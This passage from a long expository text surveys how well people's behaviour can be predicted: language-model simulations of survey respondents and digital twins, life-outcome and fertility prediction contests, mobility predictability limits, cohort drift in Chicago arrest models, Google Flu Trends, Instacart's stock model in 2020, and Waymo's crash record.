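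In *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, Li and Ji (2026) used three language models to simulate 59,508 people from 62 countries who had taken part in an experiment on 11 ways of encouraging concern and action about climate change. The models predicted individual answers nearly as well as simple regressions fitted to human data. Their errors averaged 24 to 26 points on a 100-point scale, and the regressions' errors averaged 23 to 24. But the models' estimates of the treatment effects were off by about nine points, compared with a little over four for the regressions.

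Making the models' answers more realistic often made their predictions of effects worse. Li and Ji showed the models examples of answers from similar people, which reduced the error in individual answers for all three models but increased the error in predicted effects in eight of nine combinations of model and outcome. Claude 3 Haiku's error for climate action rose from 8 to 44 points. As with gambles, a theory helped to predict what would change. Asking the models to reason through a psychological theory of how values lead to action reduced the error in predicted effects in eight of the nine combinations.

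The errors were largest for actions. The correlation between belief in climate change and action was only 0.11 among the human participants, but 0.39 among those that GPT-4o mini simulated. The model seems to overestimate how much people act on their opinions. All three models were small and cheap, so stronger ones may do better. But a model could easily learn this mistake from text, which contains much more of what people say than of what they do.

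Batistoni and colleagues used two trials in which officials had recorded who was vaccinated, so the outcomes did not depend on what people said. One was the Swedish trial, and the other tested cash payments and a health message in rural Ghana. Without data from the trial being predicted, some models' predictions of the vaccination rate were off by as much as 75 percentage points. Four models trained on related experiments and surveys predicted effects of 45, 20, 8 and −5 points for the Swedish payment, compared with a real effect of 4.7.

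Batistoni and colleagues then trained the models on a fifth of each trial. This brought the predicted vaccination rates about as close to the real ones as chance variation allows. But the predicted treatment effects reflected those in the training fifth rather than those among the people held out for testing. The Swedish payment had raised vaccination by only 1.6 percentage points in the training fifth, and the models trained on that fifth alone forecast increases of 1.6 to 2.8 points. Across the five Swedish treatments, these models had a typical error of 2.3 to 3.0 points, compared with 2.3 for a forecast of no effect.

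In Ghana, the models learned patterns specific to the training villages rather than the general effect of a small payment on vaccination. Whether someone got vaccinated depended heavily on their village, and the description of each person named the village. In the fifth of the data used for training, the payment seemed to raise vaccination by 22 points, partly because of chance differences between villages. The models reproduced this effect in those villages but predicted only 2 to 7 points in the others, where the real effect was 13.

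These failures are consistent with Vivalt's results, because Batistoni and colleagues tested older or smaller models and used them to simulate individuals. They also point out that accuracy across many studies is weak evidence of accuracy in any one trial. Four of the five Swedish treatments changed vaccination by about two points or less, so even a forecast with Vivalt's typical error of 2.7 points could not show whether such a treatment works.

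Some researchers use simulations to supplement human data rather than replace it, an approach that *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* studies in detail. The researchers measure the model's average error on a small group of real people and subtract it from the forecasts for a larger group. Bad forecasts therefore do little harm, though the method saves much work only when the forecasts are good. In the Swedish trial, using the best model helped as much as adding up to 15% more participants, or about 250 people. A regression on four questions about vaccines was nearly as useful.

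### Copying one person

A digital twin is a language model given one person's past answers and asked to answer new questions as that person would. In 2024, Joon Sung Park and colleagues made digital twins of 1,052 Americans from two-hour interviews. They tested the twins on the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, and on personality tests and economic games.

Stanford HAI's *AI Agents Simulate 1,052 Individuals' Personalities with Impressive Accuracy* reports that the copies matched people's survey answers 85% as accurately as the people matched their own answers two weeks later. If someone repeats 80% of their answers and the copy matches 68% of them, the normalised score is 68 ÷ 80 = 85%. Normalising is reasonable because a model can't be expected to predict an answer that the person might not give again. But the score does not show how much the model knows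 about the person. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) reports that copies given only demographic facts scored about 70%, so the interview added about 15 points.

Another group asked 2,058 Americans about 500 questions over four rounds and published the answers as the Twin-2K-500 dataset. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) reports that twins built from it had an accuracy of 0.72, or 0.88 after normalisation. People's own consistency must therefore have been about 0.82.

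Peng and colleagues invited these people back for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as whether they would share an article or apply for a job. Altogether 1,784 people took part, and their twins answered the same questions. Accuracy measures how close the twin's answer is to the person's. If a person chooses 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin chooses 6, the answers differ by one-sixth of the scale's range, so the accuracy is 0.833.

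| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| (Random answers, no model) | 0.629 | 0.001 |

The twins' accuracy was 0.748, only slightly above the 0.734 for a model that knew nothing about the person. *Item-Mean Surrogates* found that earlier work had left out this comparison. The correlation, which measures whether the twins of people with higher answers also give higher answers, was only about 0.20, so the twins' answers account for about 4% of the differences between people.

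A model can have a high normalised score and a low correlation if people give similar answers. For example, if four people choose 4, 5, 5 and 6 on a scale from 1 to 7, a model that always predicts 5 is wrong by half a point on average, so its accuracy is 0.917. If the people's own answers also change by half a point on average when they are asked again, their consistency is 0.917 too. The model's normalised score is then 100%, even though it predicts the same answer for all four people.

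Accuracy can also fail to reflect real information about a person, such as how they compare with others. In an example from Peng and colleagues, two people rate their lack of control at 2 and 4. If their digital twins predict 3 and 3, each prediction is off by one point. Predictions of 3 and 5 are also off by one point each, but they correctly show who feels less in control. A company that wants to know which customers are most likely to buy needs the correct order more than the exact answers.

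Park's group reported much higher correlations, including 0.80 for personality. Peng and colleagues explain that Park's group calculated these correlations across questions for each person rather than across people for each question. Nearly everyone agrees more strongly that they love their children than that they enjoy traffic jams. A model that reproduces only such shared differences between questions will give answers that correlate with almost anyone's.

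Newer models did not solve the problem. Peng and colleagues tried GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, among others, but got the highest correlation, 0.232, from the older GPT-4.1 on its least random setting. The behavioural model Centaur did worse than GPT-4.1. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) reached a similar conclusion about personality questionnaires. In many tests the models' answers stayed close to the population average, and only GPT-4 showed convincing, though limited, signs of copying individuals.

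Which questions the record includes seems to matter more than how many. In Sweden, where the questionnaire had asked about attitudes to vaccines, models trained on part of the trial predicted who would get vaccinated with 15% to 17% less squared error than using the group's rate for everyone. A simple regression on four of those questions did almost as well. In Ghana, the record contained no such questions, and the models could not predict who would get vaccinated.

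### Simulated people vary too little

For 154 of the 164 outcomes, the twins in Peng's study gave less varied answers than the people they copied. The twins' answers were also closer to those of a model given no personal information than to those of the real people.

Too little variation in simulated answers matters most to anyone interested in unusual people. Suppose that people's answers on a 100-point scale follow a bell curve with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 20. About one answer in 15 is then above 80. If the simulated answers follow a bell curve with the same average but a standard deviation of 10, only about one in 740 is above 80.

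The twins' averages also differed from the human averages by 0.35 standard deviations, which Peng and colleagues say is roughly the error to expect from asking ten people at random. Compared with their human counterparts, the twins tended to express more trust in others, object less to algorithms in hiring, and answer every factual question correctly. They were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate political views.

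But predictions should sometimes vary less than people's answers do. A forecaster who knows little about someone should guess close to the average, because a guess far from it will usually be less accurate. If the available information correlates with people's answers at 0.2, the guesses with the smallest squared error have a standard deviation a fifth as large as that of the answers, or 4 instead of 20 on the 100-point scale. Simulating the whole population requires adding the missing variation back at random, which makes individual predictions less accurate.

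## Predictions checked against later lives, movements and arrests

Most tests of language models as stand-ins for people compare them with answers that people gave in a single session. Lenders and courts forecast years of someone's life, and researchers can check these forecasts only by following people for as long. Studies of grades, evictions and births found that even detailed records leave much about individuals unexplained. A study of arrests in Chicago found that predictions based on one generation's records can be far off for the next.

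### Grades, evictions and births

American researchers have followed thousands of families who had a child in a large city around 2000. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes the Fragile Families Challenge, a contest based on this study. The organisers gave 160 teams 12,942 variables about 4,242 families, mostly from the child's first nine years. For half of the families, the teams also received six outcomes from when the child was 15: the child's grades and perseverance, eviction, material hardship, and whether the main caregiver had lost a job or joined a training programme. The teams had to predict the same outcomes for the other half.

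The organisers compared each team's squared error with the error from predicting the training average for everyone. A score (R²) of 0 means no improvement on that average, and 1 means perfect prediction. The best scores were about 0.2 for grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. For grades, a score of 0.2 means the typical error was only about 11% smaller than if the team had predicted the average grade for every child (√0.8 ≈ 0.89).

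A simple benchmark did nearly as well as the best entries and better than many others. It used the mother's race, education and marital status at the child's birth, plus the same outcome, or a similar measure, from when the child was nine. The teams used very different methods but made similar predictions. For each outcome, even the two most different entries were closer to each other than the best entry was to the truth.

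The test families were held out from the same study as the training families, and researchers recorded both groups' outcomes in the same round of interviews. The test therefore did not measure transfer, and these low scores are not evidence that the record had gone out of date.

Savcisens, Eliassi-Rad and colleagues (2023), in *Using Sequences of Life-events to Predict Human Lives*, argue that more detailed data make individual lives much more predictable. Their model, life2vec, treats a life as a sequence of events, as a language model treats a text as a sequence of words. They trained it on Danish registers of health, work, income and residence from 2008 to 2015, and used it to predict which people aged 30 to 55 would die in the next four years. It scored 0.41 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, which was 11% better than the other methods they tried.

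This score is a kind of correlation, so its square, about 0.17, can be compared with the Fragile Families scores. It is close to the best score for grades. The comparison is rough because the outcomes are so different, but it does not suggest that daily records of a whole country made individuals easy to predict. *LifeSentence* (2026) reports that a newer language model trained on life histories correctly predicted both a person's next major event and its timing 35.3% of the time. That was more than twice as often as the next-best model, but accuracy fell for people in their twenties, when major events come close together.

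*Births are difficult to predict* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest in which 147 researchers used data up to 2020 to try to predict which Dutch residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child between 2021 and 2023. All teams could use a survey that asked about health, values, relationships and plans for children, with known outcomes for 1,382 people. Twelve teams also used national government registers covering nearly six million people.

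The organisers scored the models by F1, which is high only if most of the people a model predicts will have a child do have one, and the model also identifies most of those who do.

| Data | Share of people named who had a child | Share of new parents found | F1 | Estimated ceiling for F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registers | 55% | 64% | 0.59 | 0.88 to 0.96 |
| Survey | 91% | 66% | 0.76 | 0.86 to 0.94 |

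The survey model's lead is partly misleading, because a high F1 is easier to reach when the outcome is more common. Among survey members with known outcomes, 22% had a child, compared with 15% of all residents in the age range. Much of this difference arose because people dropped out of the survey. When Sivak and colleagues filled in missing outcomes from the registers, the share of people with a child in the survey's training data fell to 15%. After corrections for the difference, the survey model scored between 0.63 and 0.68, still no worse than the register model.

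Much of the survey's advantage came from asking people whether they planned to have a child, and when. A model that used only this answer scored 0.64. The registers contain no such question, and sophisticated methods did not make up for its absence. A life2vec-type model and a language model trained on life histories both scored 0.57, slightly less than a standard method based on decision trees. The contest closed in October 2024, so it did not test more recent language models.

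### Chance, missing causes and too few cases

To find out why the Fragile Families forecasts were so poor, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, interviewed 40 of the families. They divide the average squared error into two parts:

average squared error = spread of outcomes among people with identical records + squared error in the estimated average for those people.

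Prediction error can be split into irreducible error and learning error. No method can remove irreducible error without a different record, because it includes the effects of chance and of causes missing from the record. Learning error shrinks as the number of cases grows.

The interviews gave examples of causes missing from the record. A girl the researchers call Bella did worse at school than predicted after her father died and her mother became depressed. Both happened after she was nine, so no earlier survey could have recorded them. Charles had a predicted grade average of 3.15 on a scale from 1 to 4 but reported 1.75 for a term when he attended online school from the basement and played video games. His grades recovered after his mother moved him back upstairs.

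Other causes existed before the age of nine, but the survey missed them or measured them crudely. Lola did better than predicted, perhaps because an elderly neighbour got her ready for school each morning and her grandparents helped her get into a better school. Hennessey had answered that she was "not very close" to her mother, the lowest of four possible answers. Her mother sometimes threw her out of the house, but that answer could not distinguish Hennessey from children with milder problems.

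Adding more questions would reduce the irreducible error but could increase the learning error, because fewer children would fit each more detailed description. Even a model with 1,000 variables and all their pairwise combinations would have 500,500 quantities to estimate, and the teams had only 2,121 children with known grades to learn from.

The Dutch contest gives a better idea of how much each source of error matters. To estimate how much of the error was due to chance, Sivak and colleagues simulated people for whom having a child depended only on age, having a partner, wanting a child, and luck. Luck determined how quickly they conceived, whether the pregnancy survived and whether contraception failed. The ceilings in the table are the scores of a model given every factor except luck. The real ceilings may be lower, because chance also affects people's jobs and relationships.

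The register model's score hardly improved after the first 100,000 people, although the researchers had about four million to train on. A shortage of training cases therefore cannot explain most of the remaining gap. Missing causes, imperfect methods and other kinds of chance must account for most of it.

A sample can be representative even when individual outcomes depend partly on chance. The Dutch organisers assigned households to training or testing at random. The share of people who had a child in the training group could therefore be used to predict the share in the test group to within about a tenth of a percentage point, even though the best model missed more than a third of the individual parents.

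A shortage of cases gives only limited support to the claim that human behaviour cannot be sampled. Every child is unique when described by all 12,942 variables, but predictions from four variables were nearly as accurate.

Missing causes support the claim more strongly, because their frequency can change without warning. Some of the training families lost a parent after the child was nine, so the average grade in the record already reflects such losses. If an epidemic made them much more common, the forecast average would be wrong too, and the earlier surveys would not show it. Neither contest tested for this kind of change. Sivak and colleagues suggest repeating theirs with later generations to see whether the patterns behind births are stable.

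### Where people will be in the next hour

People's movements are much easier to predict than their births, at least over short periods. Song, Qu and colleagues (2010), in *Limits of Predictability in Human Mobility*, studied three months of phone records from 45,000 people. The records gave the nearest phone tower for each call, and each tower served about three square kilometres on average. The researchers estimated that the best possible method could correctly predict a person's tower in the next hour about 93% of the time. The figure was nearly the same for people who stayed near home and people who regularly travelled hundreds of kilometres.

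The limit comes from entropy, which measures how uncertain an observer is about the next location after seeing the earlier ones. An entropy of S bits is equivalent to choosing among 2ˢ equally likely places. A typical person in the data used about 64 towers, so random movement would have an entropy of 6 bits. Once Song and colleagues took account of how often and in what order people visited each tower, the typical entropy fell to 0.8 bits, equivalent to choosing among 2⁰·⁸ ≈ 1.74 places.

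Fano's inequality, a result from information theory, turns this entropy into a limit on accuracy. Suppose a method names the right place with probability Π. Someone who knows its guess is still unsure whether the guess is right and, if it is wrong, which of the other N − 1 places is correct. The entropy can't be larger than these two uncertainties combined:

S ≤ H(Π) + (1 − Π) × log₂(N − 1),

where H(Π) = −Π log₂ Π − (1 − Π) log₂(1 − Π). With 64 places and Π = 0.93, the right-hand side is 0.366 + 0.418 = 0.784 bits, about the same as the measured entropy of 0.8. If a method were right much more often, the right-hand side would be too small, so the limit is about 93%.

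Much of this predictability comes from people staying where they are. Ikanovic and Mollgaard (2016), in *An alternative approach to the limits of predictability in human mobility*, used location data from the phones of 604 participants in a Copenhagen study, most of them students. With hourly steps and map squares about as large as Song's tower areas, they estimated a predictability limit of 95.5%. But guessing that a person would still be in the same square was right 88.3% of the time. Shorter time steps and larger squares raise both figures towards 100%, because hardly anyone leaves a large area within a few minutes.

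Ikanovic and Mollgaard then ignored how long people stayed and asked only where they would go next. The estimated limit on predictive accuracy fell to 71%. A simple method that predicted the place a person most often went to from their current location was right 40% of the time. A figure for how predictable people are therefore means little without a time step, a map and a definition of the next event.

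Some of the published limits on predictability are also wrong, because predictors have beaten them. In *Approaching the limit of predictability in human mobility*, Lu, Wetter and colleagues estimated a limit of 88% for 500,000 phone users in Côte d'Ivoire. But Kulkarni, Mahalunkar and colleagues (2019) report in *Examining the Limits of Predictability of Human Mobility* that a predictor in Lu and colleagues' study was right 91% of the time on average, using only the current location. They also found that neural networks could exceed the supposed limit on other data.

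They blame the way researchers estimate entropy, by measuring how far a record of locations can be compressed. This method misses connections between visits far apart in time, so it makes movement look more random than it is. *Ineffectiveness of Dictionary Coding to Infer Predictability Limits of Human Mobility* (2018) adds that the method usually overestimates entropy, especially when records are short. Song's sample was also selective, since it included only people who used their phones often. *Multiscale entropy rate analysis of complex mobile agents* notes that most of these people lived in cities.

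### Old places and new ones

Three months is too short to show slow changes in where people go. *Evidence for a Conserved Quantity in Human Mobility* (Alessandretti, Sapiezynski and colleagues, 2016) analysed the movements of about 40,000 people in four datasets lasting 10 to 24 months. The number of familiar places a typical person had stayed constant at about 25, but the places themselves kept changing and overlapped less with that person's earlier ones over time. Individual movement is therefore not stationary over months. Models of movement matched the data better when simulated people remembered only their recent visits.

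This finding fits both sides of the dispute between Schlenker and Gergen about lasting laws of behaviour. The number of familiar places is a stable and fairly general regularity, but it does not help predict where a particular person will be on a given day.

The number of places a person had visited grew roughly in proportion to time raised to the power 0.7, so doubling the length of the record added about 60% more places. New places kept appearing, but they made up a shrinking share of the record. Blanchard's theorem requires this kind of slowdown for a learner that keeps updating, though two years of data cannot show that it will continue.

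A place that is new to one person may be familiar to others. In *Collective Prediction of Individual Mobility Traces with Exponential Weights*, Hawelka, Sitko and colleagues (2018) predicted the hourly locations of foreign visitors in a European country. They used exponential weights, a method that gives more weight to the rules that have predicted best so far. Each rule was based on the past movements of one other visitor, from a pool of more than 10 million.

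These rules predicted movements better than the visitor's own history did for over 90% of the 1,000 visitors in the test, with an average advantage of 5%. The advantage appeared after about 14 hours. Even when a route through a country is new to a tourist, the records of enough earlier tourists usually contain most of it. The method became much less accurate when the researchers kept the records of only a small fraction of the other visitors, because many of the journeys between places were then missing.

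### A record of arrests that went out of date

*Cohort bias in predictive risk assessments of future criminal justice system involvement* (Montana, Nagin and colleagues, 2023) measured most directly what happens when a sample of people becomes outdated. The researchers used a study of 1,057 people who had lived in Chicago as children. They trained models on those born between 1979 and 1988 to predict whether police would arrest someone between the ages of 17 and 24, then applied the models to people born in the mid-1990s.

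The smaller model used six well-known risk factors, including sex, race, self-control and family poverty. The larger one used 35 facts about each person, their family and their neighbourhood. The predicted arrest rates closely matched the actual rates for the older group but were far too high for the younger group.

| What the model knew | Actual arrest rate where the model predicted 40% | Overprediction |
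|---|---|---|
| Six risk factors | 21% | 89% |
| 35 factors | 26% | 56% |
| Six factors and any arrest at 17 or 18 | 24% | 67% |
| 35 factors and any arrest at 17 or 18 | 30% | 35% |

The models that included earlier arrests predicted arrests between ages 19 and 24. *Social change and cohort differences in group-based arrest trajectories* (2021) had raised the concern that models trained on one generation might predict poorly for the next, and the question of whether criminal records could correct the error. Montana and colleagues found that the records reduced the error but did not remove it. The overprediction also appeared in every racial group and among people with very low self-control.

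More personal detail did not solve the problem because the main change affected nearly everyone. Arrests in Chicago fell sharply from the 1990s onwards, and the main types fell by at least two-thirds. A person's poverty or self-control at a given age can help show who in a generation is more likely to be arrested, but not how common arrests will be when that generation grows up. This is conditional shift, since people with the same recorded traits had different outcomes. Adding neighbourhood facts such as poverty and home ownership did not help either.

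Lowering all the predictions by the same proportion would not have corrected every error, because some risk factors were related to arrest differently in the two groups. Having a caregiver who had immigrated to the United States was associated with fewer arrests in the older group and more in the younger. Sex and self-control had almost the same association with arrest in both. Which factors changed depended on which others were in the model.

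The models' rankings of people worsened less than their predictions of the arrest rate. The larger model gave a person with an arrest a higher risk than a person without one 73% of the time in the older group and 71% in the younger. For the smaller model, the figure fell from 73% to 67%. However, models trained on the older group often picked out different people from models trained on the younger group. Their lists of the riskiest quarter overlapped by only 53% on average, compared with 25% for random lists.

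Only part of this change was in young people's behaviour. Montana and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of the same data, which attributed the difference in arrests about equally to changes in crime and in policing. The study also covers a general sample of young people in one city. Courts mostly assess people who already have an arrest, and their tools learn only from defendants whom judges released, so the size of the error may be different for those tools.

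A model trained on a period with few arrests could also err in the other direction and predict too few, because many of the downward trends in arrests have since stopped or reversed. Sampson, who co-wrote the study, argues more broadly in *Marked by Time* (2026) that changes in violence, policing and lead exposure undermine any timeless rule for predicting crime.

### How fast models decay and what retraining restores

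The Chicago study compares two generations, so it cannot show how quickly the error grew. *From Competition to Collaboration* (2026) tracked a model's accuracy over 52 weeks. The model predicts engagement with questions on Stack Exchange, a group of online forums. Its accuracy declined gradually when the researchers trained it only once. When they retrained it every three months on all the data so far, its accuracy jumped after each update, recovering most of the loss.

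Other records go out of date more slowly or less regularly. *On the retraining frequency of global models in retail demand forecasting* (2025) found that most models forecast sales no less accurately when they were retrained less often, and that training only once cut computing time by about 90%. In one of the two datasets, however, less frequent retraining worsened the models' estimates of forecast uncertainty. Sales combine the decisions of many customers, so changes in individual habits may partly cancel out.

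*How Much Fresh Data Should CTR Recalibration Use* (2026) tested predictions of clicks on advertisements and found that, contrary to the researchers' expectations, errors did not grow steadily as the training data aged. One simple model's predicted click rates were less accurate one day after the training period than three days after it. When trained on a different period, the same model showed another pattern. The calculation with a steady drift in pedestrian behaviour is therefore a poor guide to when such a model needs updating. Adjusting the predictions to recent data usually helped when they had been inaccurate, but sometimes made them worse.

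Recalibration adjusts a model's predicted probabilities to match observed rates without retraining the whole model. *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction* (2026) tested credit models on a later period and found that their predicted probabilities were off by seven to eight percentage points on average. Recalibration removed between 64% and 93% of this error. Much of what the old models had learned was therefore still useful, but the correction used outcomes from the later period, which a lender would not have when deciding on the loans.

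The same problem limits what retraining could have done in Chicago. Nobody can know who will be arrested between 17 and 24 until those people turn 25, so the newest complete record for predicting arrests among today's 17-year-olds describes people born at least eight years before them. The two groups in the Chicago study were born between 6 and 17 years apart, so even a model retrained every year could face a gap like the one that produced these errors. Predicting over a shorter period would reduce the delay. Courts often do this, but many of their tools are much older than they need to be. New York City used one from 2003 until 2020 without updating it.

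## Prediction systems in use

An arrest-risk model can be wrong for years before anyone has the outcomes needed to correct it. Companies that forecast shopping or traffic learn within weeks, and sometimes within seconds, whether their predictions were right, so they can notice when people's behaviour changes, although they do not always act on it.

### Estimating flu from web searches

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) publishes the share of doctor visits for flu-like illness, but each weekly figure arrives one to two weeks late. In 2008 Google launched Google Flu Trends to estimate the current figure from web searches. The system estimated a rate for a group, and it relied on people with flu continuing to search in the same way.

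Ginsberg, Mohebbi and colleagues (2009), in *Detecting influenza epidemics using search engine query data*, explain the method. They counted how often Americans made each of the 50 million most common searches in each week from 2003 onwards. They tested every search separately to see how closely its rise and fall matched the official figures in nine regions. Then they combined the best matches, and stopped at 45 searches because adding more made the estimates worse on held-out weeks. If Q is the share of a region's searches that are among the 45, and P is the share of doctor visits for flu-like illness, the model is

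log(P/(1 − P)) = β₀ + β₁ × log(Q/(1 − Q)).

Ginsberg and colleagues fitted two numbers, β₀ and β₁, to 1,152 data points (128 weeks in each of nine regions). Over 42 later weeks, their flu estimates had an average correlation of 0.97 with the official figures. This tested whether the model transferred to weeks after the training period, but it covered little more than one flu season.

Google's method selected searches without using any knowledge of flu. Some of the 100 best matches were about high school basketball, whose season coincides with flu season, and "oscar nominations" ranked 81st. The 45 searches that Google kept all seemed to concern illness, but even searches for a cold remedy may track winter more closely than they track flu. When swine flu spread in the spring and summer of 2009, outside the usual season, the system underestimated it. *Transparent modeling of influenza incidence*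 (Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues, 2022) reports that Google then revised the model to use about 160 searches.

The revised model instead gave estimates that were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011 to September 2013, and early in 2013 they were more than double the official figure. Google revised the model twice more and closed the service in 2015.

*Incorporating connectivity among Internet search data for enhanced influenza-like illness tracking* (Ning, Hussain and Wang, 2024) compared the system's estimates with those of other methods. The table gives the typical error in percentage points. ARGO is a later model that also uses Google searches.

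| Method | March 2009 to July 2015 | 2012–13 season | 2014–15 season |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Flu Trends | 0.77 | 2.22 | 0.32 |
| Repeating last week's official figure | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| ARGO | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.24 |

In 2012–13, Google's flu estimates had a correlation of 0.93 with the official figures. Using the previous week's official figure as the estimate gave a correlation of 0.92. Google's typical error, however, was more than four times as large as this simple method's. Its estimates rose and fell at roughly the right times but were far too high, and correlation, the measure that had made the system look so good in 2009, could not be used to detect this error.

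Google, which kept the search records, probably caused some of the flu model's errors by changing its search engine. It reported in June 2011 that it had begun to suggest additional searches, and in February 2012 that it was showing possible diagnoses to people who typed in symptoms such as a fever or a cough. Someone with the same illness might then make three flu searches instead of one, which is an example of conditional shift. Searches for flu treatments, and for how to tell flu from a cold, rose and fell with the model's errors, as expected if the new features had prompted them.

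News coverage of a severe season may also have led healthy people to search, a danger Ginsberg and colleagues pointed out in 2009. But such coverage cannot easily explain overestimates that lasted for two years. Outsiders could not work out how much each cause contributed, because Google never published its raw data (Yang and Santillana, 2015, *Accurate estimation of influenza epidemics using Google search data via ARGO*).

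### Updating on the official figures

A model that estimates flu levels from searches can adjust to a change in search behaviour if it is regularly updated against official figures. Suppose that one search in 1,000 is about flu when 2% of doctor visits are for flu, and that new search suggestions then double the number of flu searches. A fixed formula that scales its estimate with searches will now give 4%. If the official figure stays at 2% for several weeks, an updated model can learn that two searches in 1,000 now correspond to 2% of visits.

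Every week, ARGO fits a new formula to the previous 104 weeks, using both search volumes and recent official flu figures, and drops search terms that add little to the prediction. A term that stops tracking flu levels therefore loses its influence.

Even a crude use of recent data predicted well. Katsikopoulos and colleagues predicted that the CDC's flu figure for each week would equal the last one published. From 2007 to 2015 this rule was wrong by 0.20 points on average, compared with 0.38 for Google Flu Trends. The rule adjusts to any unexpected change within a week because it uses no older data. The comparison also gave it an advantage that a real forecaster would lack, because it used the CDC's final figures, which had been revised to include late reports. With the figures first published, the errors were 0.27 and 0.42.

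The searches still contained useful information. Kandula and Shaman (2019), in *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends*, corrected each Google estimate with a model that used only the Google estimates and official figures available at the time. In 2012–13, the worst season, the correction reduced the typical error across the country and its ten regions from about 2.4 points to 0.8. Adding the corrected estimates also improved forecasts one to four weeks ahead. In an earlier study, *Adaptive nowcasting of influenza outbreaks using Google searches*, Google's data reduced the average error of a constantly updated model by 16% to 53%, depending on how much past data the model used.

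These corrections were designed after the failures were known. Flu is also a favourable case because it usually rises and falls over weeks, and an independent official count arrives almost as fast.

### Shopping in the spring of 2020

The Covid pandemic quickly changed what people bought, within a matter of days. Instacart, an American company whose workers shop for groceries for its customers, uses a model to predict whether a shop will have an item in stock. The model learns from the workers' reports of which items they found. Vanian (2020), in *How Instacart fixed its A.I. and keeps up with the coronavirus pandemic*, reports that a measure of the model's accuracy fell from 93% to 61% after mid-March 2020, when customers began stockpiling toilet paper, hand gel and eggs. By 9 June it had recovered to about 85%.

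Instacart's engineers had been training the model on several weeks of reports. They cut this to ten days at most and updated the predictions every hour instead of every three. In the calculation with drifting pedestrian behaviour, the best window shrinks as drift speeds up, in proportion to the drift rate raised to the power −2/3. By this rule, if four weeks had been the right length before the pandemic, ten days would be right for change that was nearly five times as fast.

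Instacart's engineers could also act before the model had adapted to a change. By Instacart's account, the model estimates the probability that each item is in stock, and the company offers the item only if that probability is above a threshold. If the threshold is 70% and the model still gives eggs an 80% chance when the true chance has fallen to 50%, the app keeps offering them. Raising the threshold for eggs to 90% takes them off sale at once, but it also prevents some customers from ordering eggs that are on the shelf. Instacart could set different thresholds for different shops, places and kinds of product, and it found this useful because its models needed many observations to adapt to an abrupt change.

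The fall in accuracy was only partly a failure to predict customers. Supply chains were also disrupted, and Instacart took on hundreds of thousands of new workers, some of whom may have missed items that an experienced worker would have found. Later crises, such as floods in New York and a shortage of baby formula, led to smaller rises in cancelled orders. Vanian's figures end in June 2020, so they do not show whether or when the model regained its old accuracy.

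The Covid pandemic changed the meaning of the outcome that flu models predict. Covid also causes fever and coughing, so the official count of flu-like illness began to include people with Covid. For this reason, Ning and colleagues left the period after 21 March 2020 out of their main comparison. When they included the pandemic years in a comparison of state-level estimates, their updated model still had the smallest error in 47 of 51 places. Retraining can keep a model close to an official number even after that number no longer measures what its users care about.

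### The safety record of driverless cars

A driverless car shares the road with people who may do almost anything. Crash records can show whether it meets Rapaport's standard of having fewer serious accidents than human drivers, but not whether it meets Landgrebe and Smith's standard of mathematical proof. Rapaport's standard allows for kinds of accident that people seldom cause, as long as the total is lower.

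By that test, the best evidence comes from Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company. Waymo reports that its cars had driven about 271 million miles with nobody at the wheel in five American metropolitan areas by the end of June 2026. It compares their crashes with the number average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. Both counts include crashes that were someone else's fault. The table shows the approximate crash numbers implied by the reductions Waymo reports with this data and in its summary of it.

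| Kind of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| An airbag inflated | 435 | 78 | 82% |
| Any injury | 1,026 | 185 | 82% |

Three serious crashes is so few that chance could easily have made it one or eight. If the human benchmark is right, the data are compatible with a reduction of about 85% to 99%. The result has been steady, though. Waymo (2026) reported 94% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries in the previous update, which covered 220 million miles to the end of March. Quartz (2026) adds that there were 93% fewer crashes injuring pedestrians, the figure most relevant to how well the cars deal with people on foot.

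Waymo has an interest in these figures, but an outside study also found that its cars crash less often than human drivers. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, examined roughly 50 million miles. According to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026), it counted 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's own injury figures imply about 0.7 crashes per million miles, so the institute presumably counted milder crashes as well.

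Critics have questioned the comparison between Waymo's crash record and that of human drivers. Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, objects that crash data for autonomous vehicles are much harder to sort through than data for human drivers. Quartz reports the criticism that the cars drive only on urban roads the company has mapped in advance. The average may also hide differences between cities, and Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) presents Austin as the exception. A good record in Phoenix therefore does not test how the cars would perform on a mountain road or in a city where people drive differently.

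Deaths are so rare that showing a large reduction will take many more miles of driving. Road accidents kill a little over one American per 100 million miles driven, so human drivers would have been involved in only about three deaths over Waymo's total distance.

The safety record is also only indirect evidence about prediction. Vanian describes a 2020 Insurance Institute study, which argued that driverless cars could prevent crashes caused by failing to see something, but that crashes caused by wrong predictions or bad manoeuvres would be harder for them to prevent. Because driverless cars do not drink or look at their phones, they could be much safer than human drivers without being any better at foreseeing what a pedestrian will do. The figures do show that the cars can predict well enough to drive in these cities, despite the wide variety of situations they meet.

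### Why a car can manage with poor forecasts

One reason is that many errors in a forecast do not change the right action. In the earlier example, 16% of pedestrians in the old record failed to give way, compared with 40% on the new street. An error of 24 percentage points would ruin a study of pedestrian habits, but a car that slows down whenever the chance of someone stepping out is above one in 1,000 would slow down in both cases.

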